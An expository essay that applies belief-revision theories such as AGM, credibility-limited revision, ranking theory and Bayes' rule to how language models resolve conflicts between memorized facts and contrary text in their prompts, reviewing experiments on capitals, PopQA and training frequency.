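We can also keep the success postulate by taking the input to be the fact that the prompt contains the words "Kraków is the capital of Poland". The agent can hardly doubt this, so it can accept it safely. Its earlier belief that Warsaw is the only capital then conflicts with its earlier belief that the text in the prompt is reliable, and it answers "Warsaw" if it gives up the second. Friedman and Halpern treat unreliable sensors this way, by separating the reading that an agent observes from the state of the world. AGM theory can therefore describe a refusal, but only if we add a belief about the text's reliability and give it a place in the ordering, whereas other accounts deal with acceptance directly.

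### Accepting only credible sentences

In non-prioritized revision, an agent may refuse new information. David Makinson proposed one form, screened revision, in 1997. His abstract on PhilArchive describes a "pre-processor" that decides whether to revise, followed by an operation that revises while protecting certain material. The protected material is a set of core beliefs. The agent adopts a new sentence if it is consistent with the core, giving up only non-core beliefs as needed. Otherwise, the agent changes nothing.

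Hansson and colleagues made this more general in credibility-limited revision. Let *C* be the set of sentences that the agent finds credible, and let ∗ be ordinary AGM revision. The new operation, ∘, works as follows:

*K* ∘ *a* = *K* ∗ *a* if *a* is in *C*

*K* ∘ *a* = *K* otherwise

An entrenchment ordering can determine what belongs in *C*. Standard orderings put only logical truths at the top. Hansson and colleagues drop this condition, so ordinary beliefs can also rank there, and the agent refuses *a* whenever ¬*a* is at the top.

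This works like a threshold. Suppose an agent refuses any sentence whose negation is at level 3 or above. It will never give up a belief at those levels, so we can merge them into a single top level without changing its behaviour. In the original Kraków example, the belief that Kraków is not the capital was at level 1, so this agent would accept the new sentence. If that belief had been at level 4, the agent would have ignored the sentence and kept answering "Warsaw".

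The rule accepts or rejects each input as a whole, which is a problem when only part of it is incredible. Hansson and colleagues imagine a claim that Australia has both a living dinosaur and a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. Someone with no view about the tree would reject the combined claim because of the dinosaur, and so learn nothing about the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an alternative, selective revision, in which the agent can accept part of the input. This would suit a retrieved document that contains one false statement among many true ones.

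Under credibility-limited revision, an agent also either adopts the new sentence or keeps all its beliefs unchanged. Llama2-7B did neither in about a fifth of cases in the experiments by Kortukov and colleagues, dropping its old answer without giving the correct one. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) allows a similar outcome by using two levels of credibility. The agent fully accepts a sentence at the higher level. For a sentence at the lower level, it stops believing the negation but doesn't adopt the sentence. It ignores anything less credible. An agent given a lower-level sentence about Poland's capital would have no settled answer, and a model in that position might name either city or a third one.

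A fixed core would serve a model badly when the facts change. If the belief that Malabo is the capital of Equatorial Guinea were in the core, no announcement of a new capital could change it. Booth's *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision* adds a second operation that can revise the core itself.

Threshold accounts also have difficulty with accumulating evidence. An agent that refuses a sentence keeps the beliefs it had, so if its standard of credibility stays the same, it will refuse the hundredth report as it refused the first. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) develops newer operators of this kind, under which incredible sentences still have no effect on the agent's beliefs. The scientist at Pisa, who might be persuaded by repeated experiments, doesn't fit this pattern.

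### Ranks for Warsaw and Kraków

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, published in 1988, makes it possible to add up evidence. A ranking function gives each possibility a rank, either a whole number or infinity, that measures how strongly the agent disbelieves it. Rank 0 means no disbelief. The rank of a claim is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. The agent believes a claim if its negation has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief.

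Huber (2014) shows in *Belief Revision II* that ordering beliefs by the ranks of their negations produces an entrenchment ordering. Ranking theory therefore covers everything in AGM theory, and its numbers also measure how far apart the levels of entrenchment are.

In the Kraków case, the agent ranks four possibilities. It gives rank 0 to Warsaw alone being a capital, 1 to Kraków alone, 2 to neither (the capital might be Poznań), and 3 to both. Its belief that Warsaw is a capital has a firmness of 1, because the least disbelieved alternative, Kraków alone, has rank 1. Its belief that the two cities are not both capitals has a firmness of 3. These levels match those in the original entrenchment ordering.

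Suppose the agent receives evidence of strength *z* that Kraków is a capital. Under a rule Prakash Shenoy published in 1991, the agent adds *z* to the rank of every possibility in which Kraków is not a capital. It then subtracts the lowest of the four resulting ranks from all four, so that the lowest is 0 again.

| Possibility | Before | After evidence of strength 1 | After evidence of strength 2 |
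|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kraków alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Evidence of strength 1 produces a tie. The agent still believes that exactly one of the two cities is a capital, but no longer has a view on which. This matches the middle outcome in two-level credibility-limited revision. Evidence of strength 2 makes the agent believe that Kraków is the capital and Warsaw is not. In general, evidence weaker than the agent's disbelief in Kraków only weakens the belief about Warsaw, while evidence stronger than that disbelief reverses it.

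Spohn's own rule specifies how firmly the agent should hold the new belief afterwards, whereas Shenoy's specifies how far the evidence moves the belief. If an agent uses Spohn's rule to accept the sentence about Kraków with a firmness of 1, accepting it again with the same firmness changes nothing. Under Shenoy's rule, two reports of strength 1 add up to 2 and reverse the belief. That is reasonable if the reports are independent but not if the second is a copy of the first, so the agent has to judge which is the case.

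Fermé and Rott (2004), in *Revision by comparison*, object that nobody has made the meaning of these numbers very clear. They propose instead that an agent should accept a new claim at least as firmly as some belief it already has. In their example, a colleague says that Graham is negotiating with XXXL Company. We might accept this as firmly as an earlier report, from someone no more trustworthy, that Medium Size Company had offered him a job. But if our belief in that offer is too weak to overcome our doubts about XXXL, the comparison may lead us to doubt both reports.

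Huber interprets the numbers by counting sources. The entrenchment of an agent's disbelief in a claim depends on how many independent, minimally reliable sources would have to assert the claim before the agent stopped disbelieving it. In the Kraków case, one source would end the disbelief, and a second would make the agent believe the claim. This suggests an experiment in which researchers add sources one at a time until a belief gives way. Huber notes, however, that actual sources are usually neither independent nor minimally reliable.

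Ranks also determine what Sophia should doubt when she hears a forecast of rain for Tuesday and Wednesday, and Tuesday turns out sunny. In Huber's numbers, she had accepted with a firmness of 13 that the forecast predicted rain, but by then she believed with a firmness of only 6 that forecasts are always reliable. She therefore concludes that she heard the forecast correctly and that forecasts aren't always reliable. She also regains her original belief that Wednesday will be sunny, since only the forecast had made her give it up.

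### Prior odds and the evidence from a source

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, describes the same competition between old belief and new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of the two answers before the agent reads the text. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the text would be if its answer were true than if the memorized answer were true. Suppose an agent considers Warsaw 99 times as probable as Kraków, and a source is 20 times as likely to name Kraków if Kraków is the capital than if Warsaw is. After the source names Kraków, the odds are 99 to 20 in favor of Warsaw, a probability of 99/119, or about 83%. A second independent source of the same quality changes the odds to 99 to 400, which reduces the probability of Warsaw to about 20%. A third reduces it to about 1%.

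A model that always outputs the more probable answer will output "Warsaw" after one source and "Kraków" after two, so counting its answers would not show the effect of the first source.

Repeating the first sentence should add nothing. Once the agent has read the sentence, a copy is equally likely whether or not the sentence is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Many cases fall between a copy and an independent source. Suppose that a source names Kraków 80% of the time if Kraków is the capital and 4% of the time if Warsaw is, which gives the ratio of 20. If there is an even chance that the second source copied the first, it names Kraków with probability 90% if Kraków is the capital and 52% if Warsaw is. The possibility of copying therefore lowers the second source's likelihood ratio from 20 to about 1.7, and the probability that Warsaw is the capital remains at 74%.

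Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes the similarity to ranks clear. Ranks are roughly a coarse scale for odds, with each step standing for a large factor such as 100. Prior odds also measure entrenchment, much like Huber's count of sources. At 99 to 1, two sources, each with a ratio of 20, are enough to make Kraków the more probable answer. At a million to one, it takes five. Enough evidence can overturn any belief with a probability below 1, whereas a threshold account implies that some beliefs cannot be overturned by any text.

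### Whether models update like this

Researchers have fitted the odds calculation to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used questions that asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, with answers that suited a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in the same way. Where *N* is the number of examples, their formula is:

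log odds of the persona = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

Here *b* is the prior log odds, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *α* reduces the effect of later examples. Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model towards or away from the persona by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, a method called steering. Steering adds a constant to the formula, so it acts like a change in the prior.

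For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions on data not used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities across five personas. It also predicted how many examples the model needed before the persona became more probable than its default behaviour, with a correlation of 0.97. As examples were added, behaviour changed slowly at first, then rapidly around this crossover point, then levelled off. The Warsaw example shows why. All three sources are equally strong, but the first lowers the probability of Warsaw by 16 percentage points, the second by 63 and the third by 19.

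This supports describing the effect of context on a model as a prior combined with accumulating evidence. It isn't yet evidence about memorized facts, because a persona is a way of answering, not a claim about the world. Bigelow and colleagues also tested the formula on a task with swapped sentiment labels, but that too required the model to learn a convention. The formula has four adjustable numbers and fits average behaviour better than individual responses. The discount *α* also departs from the simple calculation, in which each independent example would add the same amount to the log odds.

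Other tests compare models with Bayes' rule directly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed the rule more closely, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of the number of weights. But every model tested changed its probabilities too little. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that when models revised their beliefs about hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's type of strategy, their updates moved away from the Bayesian ones as the interaction went on. Bayes' rule is therefore more useful as a standard for judging models than as a full description of them.

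### Frequency, confidence and centrality

To test any of these accounts, researchers need to know how firm a belief is before they challenge it. They might use any of three measures, and the word "entrenchment" could refer to each of them:

- Frequency is how often the training data stated the fact.
- Confidence is how probable the model considers its answer when the prompt contains no supporting text.
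- Centrality, as in Quine's web of belief, is how much else would have to change with the belief.

Confidence is the natural measure for the odds calculation. Frequency is a plausible cause of confidence, since training makes repeated text more probable.

Frequency, confidence and centrality can rank the same beliefs differently. Many documents repeat the nursery rhyme in which Jack and Jill went up the hill, while hardly anyone has reason to write that Warsaw and Kraków are different cities, so frequency ranks the belief about the rhyme higher. A competent model should be almost certain of both, so confidence ranks them about equally. Centrality ranks the belief about the cities higher, because giving it up would require the model to revise its beliefs about Polish geography, history and railways, whereas almost nothing depends on where Jack and Jill went.

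Frequency and confidence can also differ when a fact changes. If a model is trained on data up to late 2026, its training data may include far more documents that give Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea, yet the model may assign a higher probability to Ciudad de la Paz because the newer documents name it.

There is some evidence that confidence, as researchers often measure it, doesn't predict resistance to contrary context well. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched when other speakers in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis. All 995 answers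 had the same consistency score, but only some changed.

However, 30 correct answers out of 30 is a coarse measure. A model with a 97% chance of answering a question correctly each time would get all 30 right about 40% of the time. Its prior odds on that question would be only 32 to 1, while its odds on another question in the same set might be a million to 1. Differences in confidence that the test couldn't detect might therefore explain some of the differences in resistance.

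A coin experiment separates confidence from firmness more clearly. Two people start by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. One then sees one head in two tosses, and the other sees 20 heads in 40. Both should put the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.5. If that toss lands heads, the first person should move to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction the content of a belief, and defines the belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth.

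Nine models saw either a full list of coin tosses or just the total numbers of heads and tails, and then saw further tosses. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin, so 64 tosses should have a weight of 64 in either. Across the models, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a model first reasoned and wrote the counts into its context, the weight was between 58 and 67 in either form.

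Li and colleagues tested beliefs that models formed from context, and concluded that models hold an answer without the evidence behind it and work out the answer's weight again by rereading the text. A memorized fact has no such text to reread, so it is unclear what would determine its weight. The probability a model gives to "Warsaw" may therefore be a poor guide to how much evidence it would take to change the answer.

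### Five predictions

The accounts differ in what they require, but together they give five predictions that experiments on models can test.

1. Firmer beliefs resist more. If the contrary text is equally strong evidence in each case, a model should keep more of the memorized facts that it held firmly beforehand. This comes from ranking theory and Bayes' rule, in which a firmer belief takes more evidence to overturn. Credibility-limited revision gives a cruder version, in which resistance jumps from none to complete at the threshold. AGM theory alone gives no such prediction. Researchers have to measure firmness before the conflict, by frequency, confidence or centrality, or the prediction is circular.

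2. One ordering holds across wordings. This comes from the extensionality postulate of AGM theory, which credibility-limited revision keeps by treating logically equivalent sentences as equally credible. In its strict form, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should never change the result. Bayes' rule allows some variation, because careful prose may be a sign of a reliable source. A more careful wording could then make a model follow the context more often in general. But if the belief about Warsaw outlasts the belief about Malabo under one wording, it should normally do so under another.

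3. Repetition without new evidence changes little. Under Bayes' rule, a copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and under Spohn's rule, accepting a sentence twice with the same firmness is no different from accepting it once. AGM theory implies that learning something the agent already believes leaves its belief set unchanged. Friedman and Halpern object that hearing it again might still make the belief firmer, which would matter at the next revision. A second copy can also carry a little evidence, since it makes a typing error less likely. Fouilhé and colleagues tested repetition by printing the false sentence once, twice, four times or eight times before the question, and even one extra copy made a large difference.

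4. Central beliefs outlast peripheral ones. This comes from the interpretations of entrenchment that Gärdenfors and Quine proposed, and the AGM postulates don't require it. Screened revision makes the same prediction if the protected core consists of central beliefs. A fair test has to compare central and peripheral facts that appeared about equally often in training, because central facts may also be common ones.

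5. The model revises the consequences of a dropped belief and keeps the rest. The first half comes from the closure and consistency postulates of AGM theory. A model that accepts Kraków as the only capital should also say that Poland's capital is in the south of the country. The second half depends on the entrenchment ordering, since the postulates allow an agent to discard all its old beliefs whenever it meets a contradiction. Ranking theory makes this half more precise: if a belief is independent of the new sentence, its firmness doesn't change. The belief that Paris is the capital of France should therefore be as firm as before. What counts as a consequence also depends on how the agent came to hold each belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote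 for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob bases the second on his belief that she will vote for the subsidy exactly if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob no longer does.

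## How often a fact appeared in training

The easiest way to test the prediction that firmer beliefs better resist contrary text is to measure firmness by how often a fact appeared in training, which researchers can estimate before they challenge the fact.

Frequencies differ widely between facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted the mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo-2-13B, an open research model. A few, including the United States and France, appeared very often, and the vast majority appeared far less. Larger countries also tended to be mentioned more (the logarithms of area and mention count had a correlation of 0.62). Frequently mentioned countries therefore differ from rarely mentioned ones in other ways too, and one of those differences could explain a link between frequency and resistance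 to contrary context.

### Famous countries keep their capitals

Most of this work starts from the 2023 capitals experiment. Yu and colleagues searched the Pile, the 210 million documents used to train Pythia, for each country, each capital, and each pairing of a country and a city in the same document. They then sorted the countries into ten groups of about 25, from the rarest to the most common, with about 6,200 prompts in each group. China and Beijing were among the most common pairs, and Guinea-Bissau and Bissau were among the rarest.

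The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often Pythia-1.4B gave its memorized capital and the less often it gave the false one. The other Pythia and GPT-2 models behaved similarly, especially the larger ones. (OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so for those models the Pile counts are only an approximation.)

The false city's frequency also mattered. Models were less likely to accept a common city such as Beijing as another country's capital than a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. A single firmness score for each memorized fact can't explain this, because the memorized fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, is the same in both cases. An entrenchment ordering could explain it if models treat a city as the capital of only one country. "The capital of Poland is Beijing" would then conflict with what a model has memorized about China as well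 as about Poland, and it has probably memorized much less about Micronesia. Yu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### The same test on 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They tested 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Ministral-3 (Mistral) families. The training data for most of these models is private, so the researchers estimated each country's frequency from how often its name appears in a mixed collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia.

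They counted a model as supporting the frequency effect if the rank correlation between a country's frequency and the model's retention rate was at least 0.3, and retention was at least five percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen models met both conditions. Seven more gave weaker support, six showed no clear effect, and Qwen3-Base-14B showed a very slight effect in the opposite direction. The table gives retention rates for some of these models.

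| Model | Rarest tenth | Fifth tenth | Most common tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 37.7% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 5.9% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 8.6% | 24.2% | 41.3% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 31.8% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 12.6% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct-14B | 62.6% | 98.0% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

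Unlearned capitals can't fully explain why Pythia-12B had low retention for rare countries. Models of its size recalled at least 85% of capitals when nothing contradicted them. Even if all the capitals it didn't know belonged to the rarest countries, they would fill only the bottom tenth and half of the next. Yet among the remaining countries, whose capitals it had almost certainly memorized, retention still rose with frequency, from 16.1% in the third tenth to 74.5% in the top tenth.

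The models without an effect need separate explanations. Qwen3-14B kept its memorized capital in under 3% of cases for every group of countries, so there was almost no retention for frequency to influence. It did know the capitals, since it gave the memorized answer 95% of the time when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question with the words "Of course, the capital of". Ministral-3 Instruct-14B kept its answer in about 80% of cases or more in every group above the rarest, so its retention had little room to rise. But Qwen3-Base-14B kept between 21% and 32% of its answers in every group, which left plenty of room for an effect.

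Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the Qwen3 exceptions. One is that a model trained on far more text may store even rare capitals firmly, so that frequency stops making a difference. Qwen3 models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia. However, the four smaller Qwen3-Base models were trained on the same amount and all clearly show the effect, so the amount of text could explain the exceptions only in combination with model size. The gap between the most common and rarest tenths shrinks from 64 points at 4 billion weights to 33 at 8 billion and disappears at 14 billion, which hints at such a combination. But the two smallest models had gaps of 40 and 35 points, so the gap doesn't shrink steadily with size.

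Their other explanation is that word frequency on the web may poorly reflect Qwen3's training data. This is a reasonable concern for any model with private training data, but the same word frequencies predict retention in the smaller Qwen3-Base models, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.72. If the whole family was trained on similar text, a poor measure should have weakened the effect at every size. The better of the two explanations is that storage improves with both data and model size, though nobody has tested this directly.

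### Obscure and famous questions

Questions about capitals are an unusually narrow test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 450 questions from PopQA, which is built from Wikipedia's sister database Wikidata. Most are about creative works, such as who directed a film. Popularity is measured by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia article. The 150 most obscure subjects had between 27 and 373 views, and the 150 most famous had between 2,893 and 492,490.

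Five models first answered each question unaided. They then received a false sentence followed by the question, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of an obscure film that Gus Trikonis directed. A second version was a conversation in which the model's previous turn was its own unaided answer. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. The table shows how often each model gave the false sentence's answer.

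| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After committing, obscure | After committing, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When given only the sentence, most models followed it almost every time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. The sentence may have been strong enough to outweigh every memorized answer, so this doesn't show that the models held all the facts equally firmly. After the models had committed to an answer, four of the five showed a large difference between obscure and famous subjects, while Gemini barely changed.

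Commitment makes the test more sensitive but also changes it. Once the model's answer is in the context, the false sentence contradicts both a memorized fact and something the model has apparently just said. A tendency to stand by earlier statements could make the model more resistant in general, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the model resists more when the fact is famous.

Llama was the only model that often resisted even without committing. Some of the false answers were absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Under Bayes' rule, an answer with a very low prior probability should lose more often. However, most of Llama's resistance came on questions it had answered correctly unaided. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence alone, the difference between obscure and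 famous subjects after commitment shrank but didn't disappear.

A regression for each model relates popularity to the odds of following the false sentence. Claude's coefficient is −0.391 for each unit of the natural logarithm of page views. Raising *e* to that power gives 0.68, so each 2.7-fold increase in views cuts the odds by about 32%. For a tenfold increase, the calculation is

*e*^(−0.391 × 2.303) ≈ 0.41

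If the odds that Claude follows the false sentence are 20 to 1 (about 95%) for one subject, they should be about 8 to 1 (89%) for a subject with ten times as many views and 3.3 to 1 (77%) for one with a hundred times as many. Gemini's coefficient, −0.50, is the largest of the five, but its margin of error runs from −0.90 to −0.10, and Jeripity Venkata treats its effect as only suggestive.

Jeripity Venkata kept the questions that the models had answered wrongly. Unaided accuracy ranged from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5. Models tend to know less about obscure subjects, so comparing obscure questions with famous ones partly means comparing guesses with memorized facts.

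Llama's results show how much this could matter. In a version where a single prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. If it had known all the famous answers and none of the obscure ones, the gap between obscure and famous questions would have been 26 points even if fame had no other effect. The actual gap was 29 points, from 82.0% for obscure questions to 52.7% for famous ones. Llama's knowledge can't have been divided so neatly, so fame probably had some effect of its own, but these results don't show how large it was.

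### Counting mentions in the training data

Page views measure what people look up, which may differ from what a model was trained on. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, with up to a billion weights, on English Wikipedia, so they knew what text the models had seen. They marked the people, places and things mentioned in each passage, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They then counted the passages in which a question's subject and answer appeared together. This count was a better predictor than page views of whether a model answered correctly.

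They also tested resistance, with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". They saved copies of the model during training and used only questions that at least one copy had answered correctly. This excludes facts the model never learned, though some of the copies they tested may not have known every answer.

Early in training, the model accepted the false answer 58% to 78% of the time. After about one pass through Wikipedia, it had become hard to sway on facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in at least 100 training steps. It remained easiest to sway on facts that had appeared in ten steps or fewer. These results support the frequency prediction more strongly than the PopQA results do, because the counts come from the actual training data and the model could, at least at one time, answer the questions.

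The model was also less likely to accept a false answer that had often appeared with the subject in training. A model trained on many texts that mention both France and Rome may have learned how they are related, which would count against Rome as the French capital. Yu and colleagues found a similar effect with common false cities.

### Does frequency cause resistance?

All the results so far are correlations. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the training text and measure the effect, which is too expensive with a full-sized model. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with a small, eight-layer model. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and degree subject, and wrote several differently worded biographies of each. They then trained the model from scratch on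 different versions of these biographies.

They regularly tested whether the model could recall facts about these people, whether it could read facts about new people from the prompt, and which answer it gave when a biography in the prompt contradicted one it had learned. The tests never used the same wording as the training text, so the model couldn't succeed by reciting a sentence.

The experiment added one feature of ordinary text at a time:

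| Training text | Reading about new people | In a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph per person in each document | The model never learns to do it | It keeps the memorized answer |
| Two differently worded paragraphs per person | It learns this before it learns to recall | It follows the context |
| The same, with 1% of facts wrong in the leading paragraph | Accuracy falls to 31.5% by the end of training | It moves from the context to memory |
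| The same, with some people far more common than others | Accuracy is 84.0% at the end | It keeps memory for common people and follows the context for rare ones |

Repetition matters because the model can copy from the first paragraph about a person when predicting the second. With only one paragraph per person, it has nothing useful to copy, so it learns only to recall. When the context contradicts what it memorized, it keeps its memorized answer only because it can't use the context at all.

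After training on two consistent paragraphs, the model followed the context in a conflict, even though it gave the correct memorized answer an average probability of 0.998 when the prompt contained no biography. When 1% of the facts in training were wrong, the model kept its memorized answer in a conflict. Its average probability without a biography was almost the same, at 0.997, so confidence can't have caused the resistance.

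Bayes' rule suggests why such a small error rate has so large an effect. Let *m* be the probability that the model's memory is right and *e* the probability that the text is wrong. If errors in both are spread evenly over the same alternatives, the number of alternatives cancels out, and the odds in favor of the memorized answer over the one in the text are

*m* / (1 − *m*) × *e* / (1 − *e*)

When the text is never wrong, *e* is zero and so are the odds in favor of memory, however good the memory is. When the text is wrong 1% of the time and the model's memory is right 99.7% of the time, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 in favor of memory. If memory is right only 90% of the time, they are 11 to 1 in favor of the text. Memory should win only when it makes fewer errors than the text. Kim and colleagues similarly explain the change by a limit on how reliable copying can be, with the model starting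 to rely on memory once its recall becomes more accurate than that limit.

The model also became worse at using facts in its context about people who weren't in its training text. Kim and colleagues suspected that it no longer got enough practice at this, because by then it could recall nearly everyone in that text. They therefore varied how often each person appeared, using a Zipfian distribution in which the hundredth most common person appears a hundredth as often as the most common one. The top 5% of people then account for about 74% of all appearances, and the bottom 5% for less than half a percent. The model couldn't memorize everyone well, so it still needed the context.

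Under these conditions, the model behaved much as Pythia does with capitals. It came to keep its memorized answers about the most common 5% of people but still followed the context on the rarest 5%, including some people whose details it could recall correctly when nothing contradicted them. This result depended on how uneven the frequencies were. With nearly even frequencies, the model again became worse at reading answers from the context, and with very uneven ones it never learned to recall most people.

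Uneven frequencies alone didn't produce this behavior. A model's confidence in a fact affects how much it resists contrary context only if the model has learned that text can be wrong. When the training text had no errors, the model was still more confident about people who appeared often than about those who appeared rarely, but it usually followed the context however confident it was. For the people who appeared most often, it kept its memorized answer 19.5% of the time, compared with 97% when the training text contained 1% errors.

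Two models could therefore hold the same facts equally firmly and still differ completely in how often they reject a contrary sentence, because one relies more on the text in its prompt. In credibility-limited revision, they would have the same entrenchment ordering but different thresholds for accepting new information. Heavy reliance on the prompt might also explain Qwen3-14B's near-zero retention for both common and rare countries, since the model's confidence in a fact would then not affect its answer. Later training can change how much a model relies on its prompt, so the cause need not be the original training text.

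The experiment used a tiny model and very regular text, and its made-up biographies lacked the kind of connections that link Warsaw to other facts about Poland. But Kim and colleagues found a similar shift in saved copies of Pythia and OLMo-7B, from following the context early in training to relying more on memory later. This is again only a correlation, but it suggests that the biography results apply at least partly to larger models.

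Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found a related result in small models that had to classify words as nouns or adjectives. A model could memorize the answer for each word or infer it from the word's position. They tested which method a model used with sentences of the form "The happy is dog", where the two methods give different answers. When word frequencies were moderately uneven, models tended to rely on memory for common words and on position for rare ones. But they learned to use position only if some words could be either a noun or an adjective, so that memory alone was not always enough. A model may therefore learn to use one source only if the other sometimes fails during training.

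### Strength and variability

Training text can repeat a fact often and also contradict it. For example, a million documents about a country's president will contain several names. The strength of a memory (how often the fact appeared) is therefore different from its variability (how many competing answers appeared). According to the odds calculation, competing answers should make a belief easier to overturn because they leave less probability for the most likely answer.

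Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *DYNAMICQA*. They collected 2,500 static questions, whose answers nobody had edited in Wikidata, and 2,495 changeable ones, whose answers had been edited more than once. They added 694 disputed questions from Wikipedia articles in which editors had repeatedly reversed each other's changes. Three models, each with about 7 billion weights, answered every question first without context and then with a Wikipedia passage. Some passages were genuine, and in others a similar but false answer replaced the original.

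A model counted as persuaded if it gave the passage's answer only after seeing the passage. Llama-2 was persuaded in 78% of cases for static facts, 61% for changeable facts and 64% for disputed ones. The figures were 71%, 52% and 63% for Mistral, and 61%, 45% and 60% for Qwen2. The number of edits also correlated more strongly than popularity with how far a passage shifted Llama-2's answers (about 0.27 versus 0.10 in absolute value). Augenstein, a co-author of the study, calls changeability the strongest and most consistent sign across models that a passage will fail to persuade. This would be a problem for retrieval, which is used largely to supply facts that change.

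But the study is weak evidence about how firmly models hold memorized facts, because the models had memorized few of the facts tested. Without a passage, they correctly answered only 9% to 13% of the static questions and 7% to 10% of the changeable ones. A few of the wrong answers to changeable questions may have been outdated facts, but many were probably guesses. So when a passage persuaded a model, the model was usually doing something closer to learning a fact than revising one. Models seldom repeated their old answer after reading the passage. Llama-2 did so for 6% of static facts and 9% of changeable ones, a much smaller difference than the one in persuasion. Passages about changeable facts may also be harder to use, for instance because they name both the previous and present holders of an office.

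Jeripity Venkata measured variability on the 450 PopQA questions by counting the edits to each subject's Wikidata entry. Edits and page views were uncorrelated (a correlation of −0.002). In a regression that pooled the five models, page views predicted resistance but edits did not. The coefficient for edits was 0.02, with a margin of error more than ten times as large.

The pooled coefficient for page views is −0.918, more than twice the coefficients of roughly −0.4 for the separate models. Adding edits to the regression can't explain the difference, because edits are unrelated to page views. The pooled regression probably used base-ten logarithms, and the separate ones natural logarithms. A tenfold increase is one unit of a base-ten logarithm but 2.303 units of a natural logarithm, and −0.918 divided by 2.303 is −0.40. If the bases do differ in this way, the results agree, and the larger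 pooled coefficient isn't evidence of a stronger effect.

The different ways the two studies counted edits explain their disagreement more convincingly than subject matter does. Marjanović and colleagues counted changes to the particular fact in question, whereas Jeripity Venkata counted changes to the subject's whole entry. Adding a photograph to a film's entry, for example, doesn't make its director any less certain. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that this broader count may have diluted the effect, but attributes the disagreement to subject matter because PopQA consists mainly of stable facts, such as who directed a film. However, Marjanović and colleagues also took their static and changeable questions from PopQA.

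Neither count measures variability inside the model. Gottesman and colleagues came closer by checking six saved copies of their largest model and counting how often its answer to a question changed from right to wrong or back. The more often the answer had changed, the more easily a false sentence overwrote the fact in the finished model. This matches the odds calculation's prediction but is the opposite of what Marjanović and colleagues found. The test also has a weakness, because the finished model may have been wrong about some of the facts that fluctuated.

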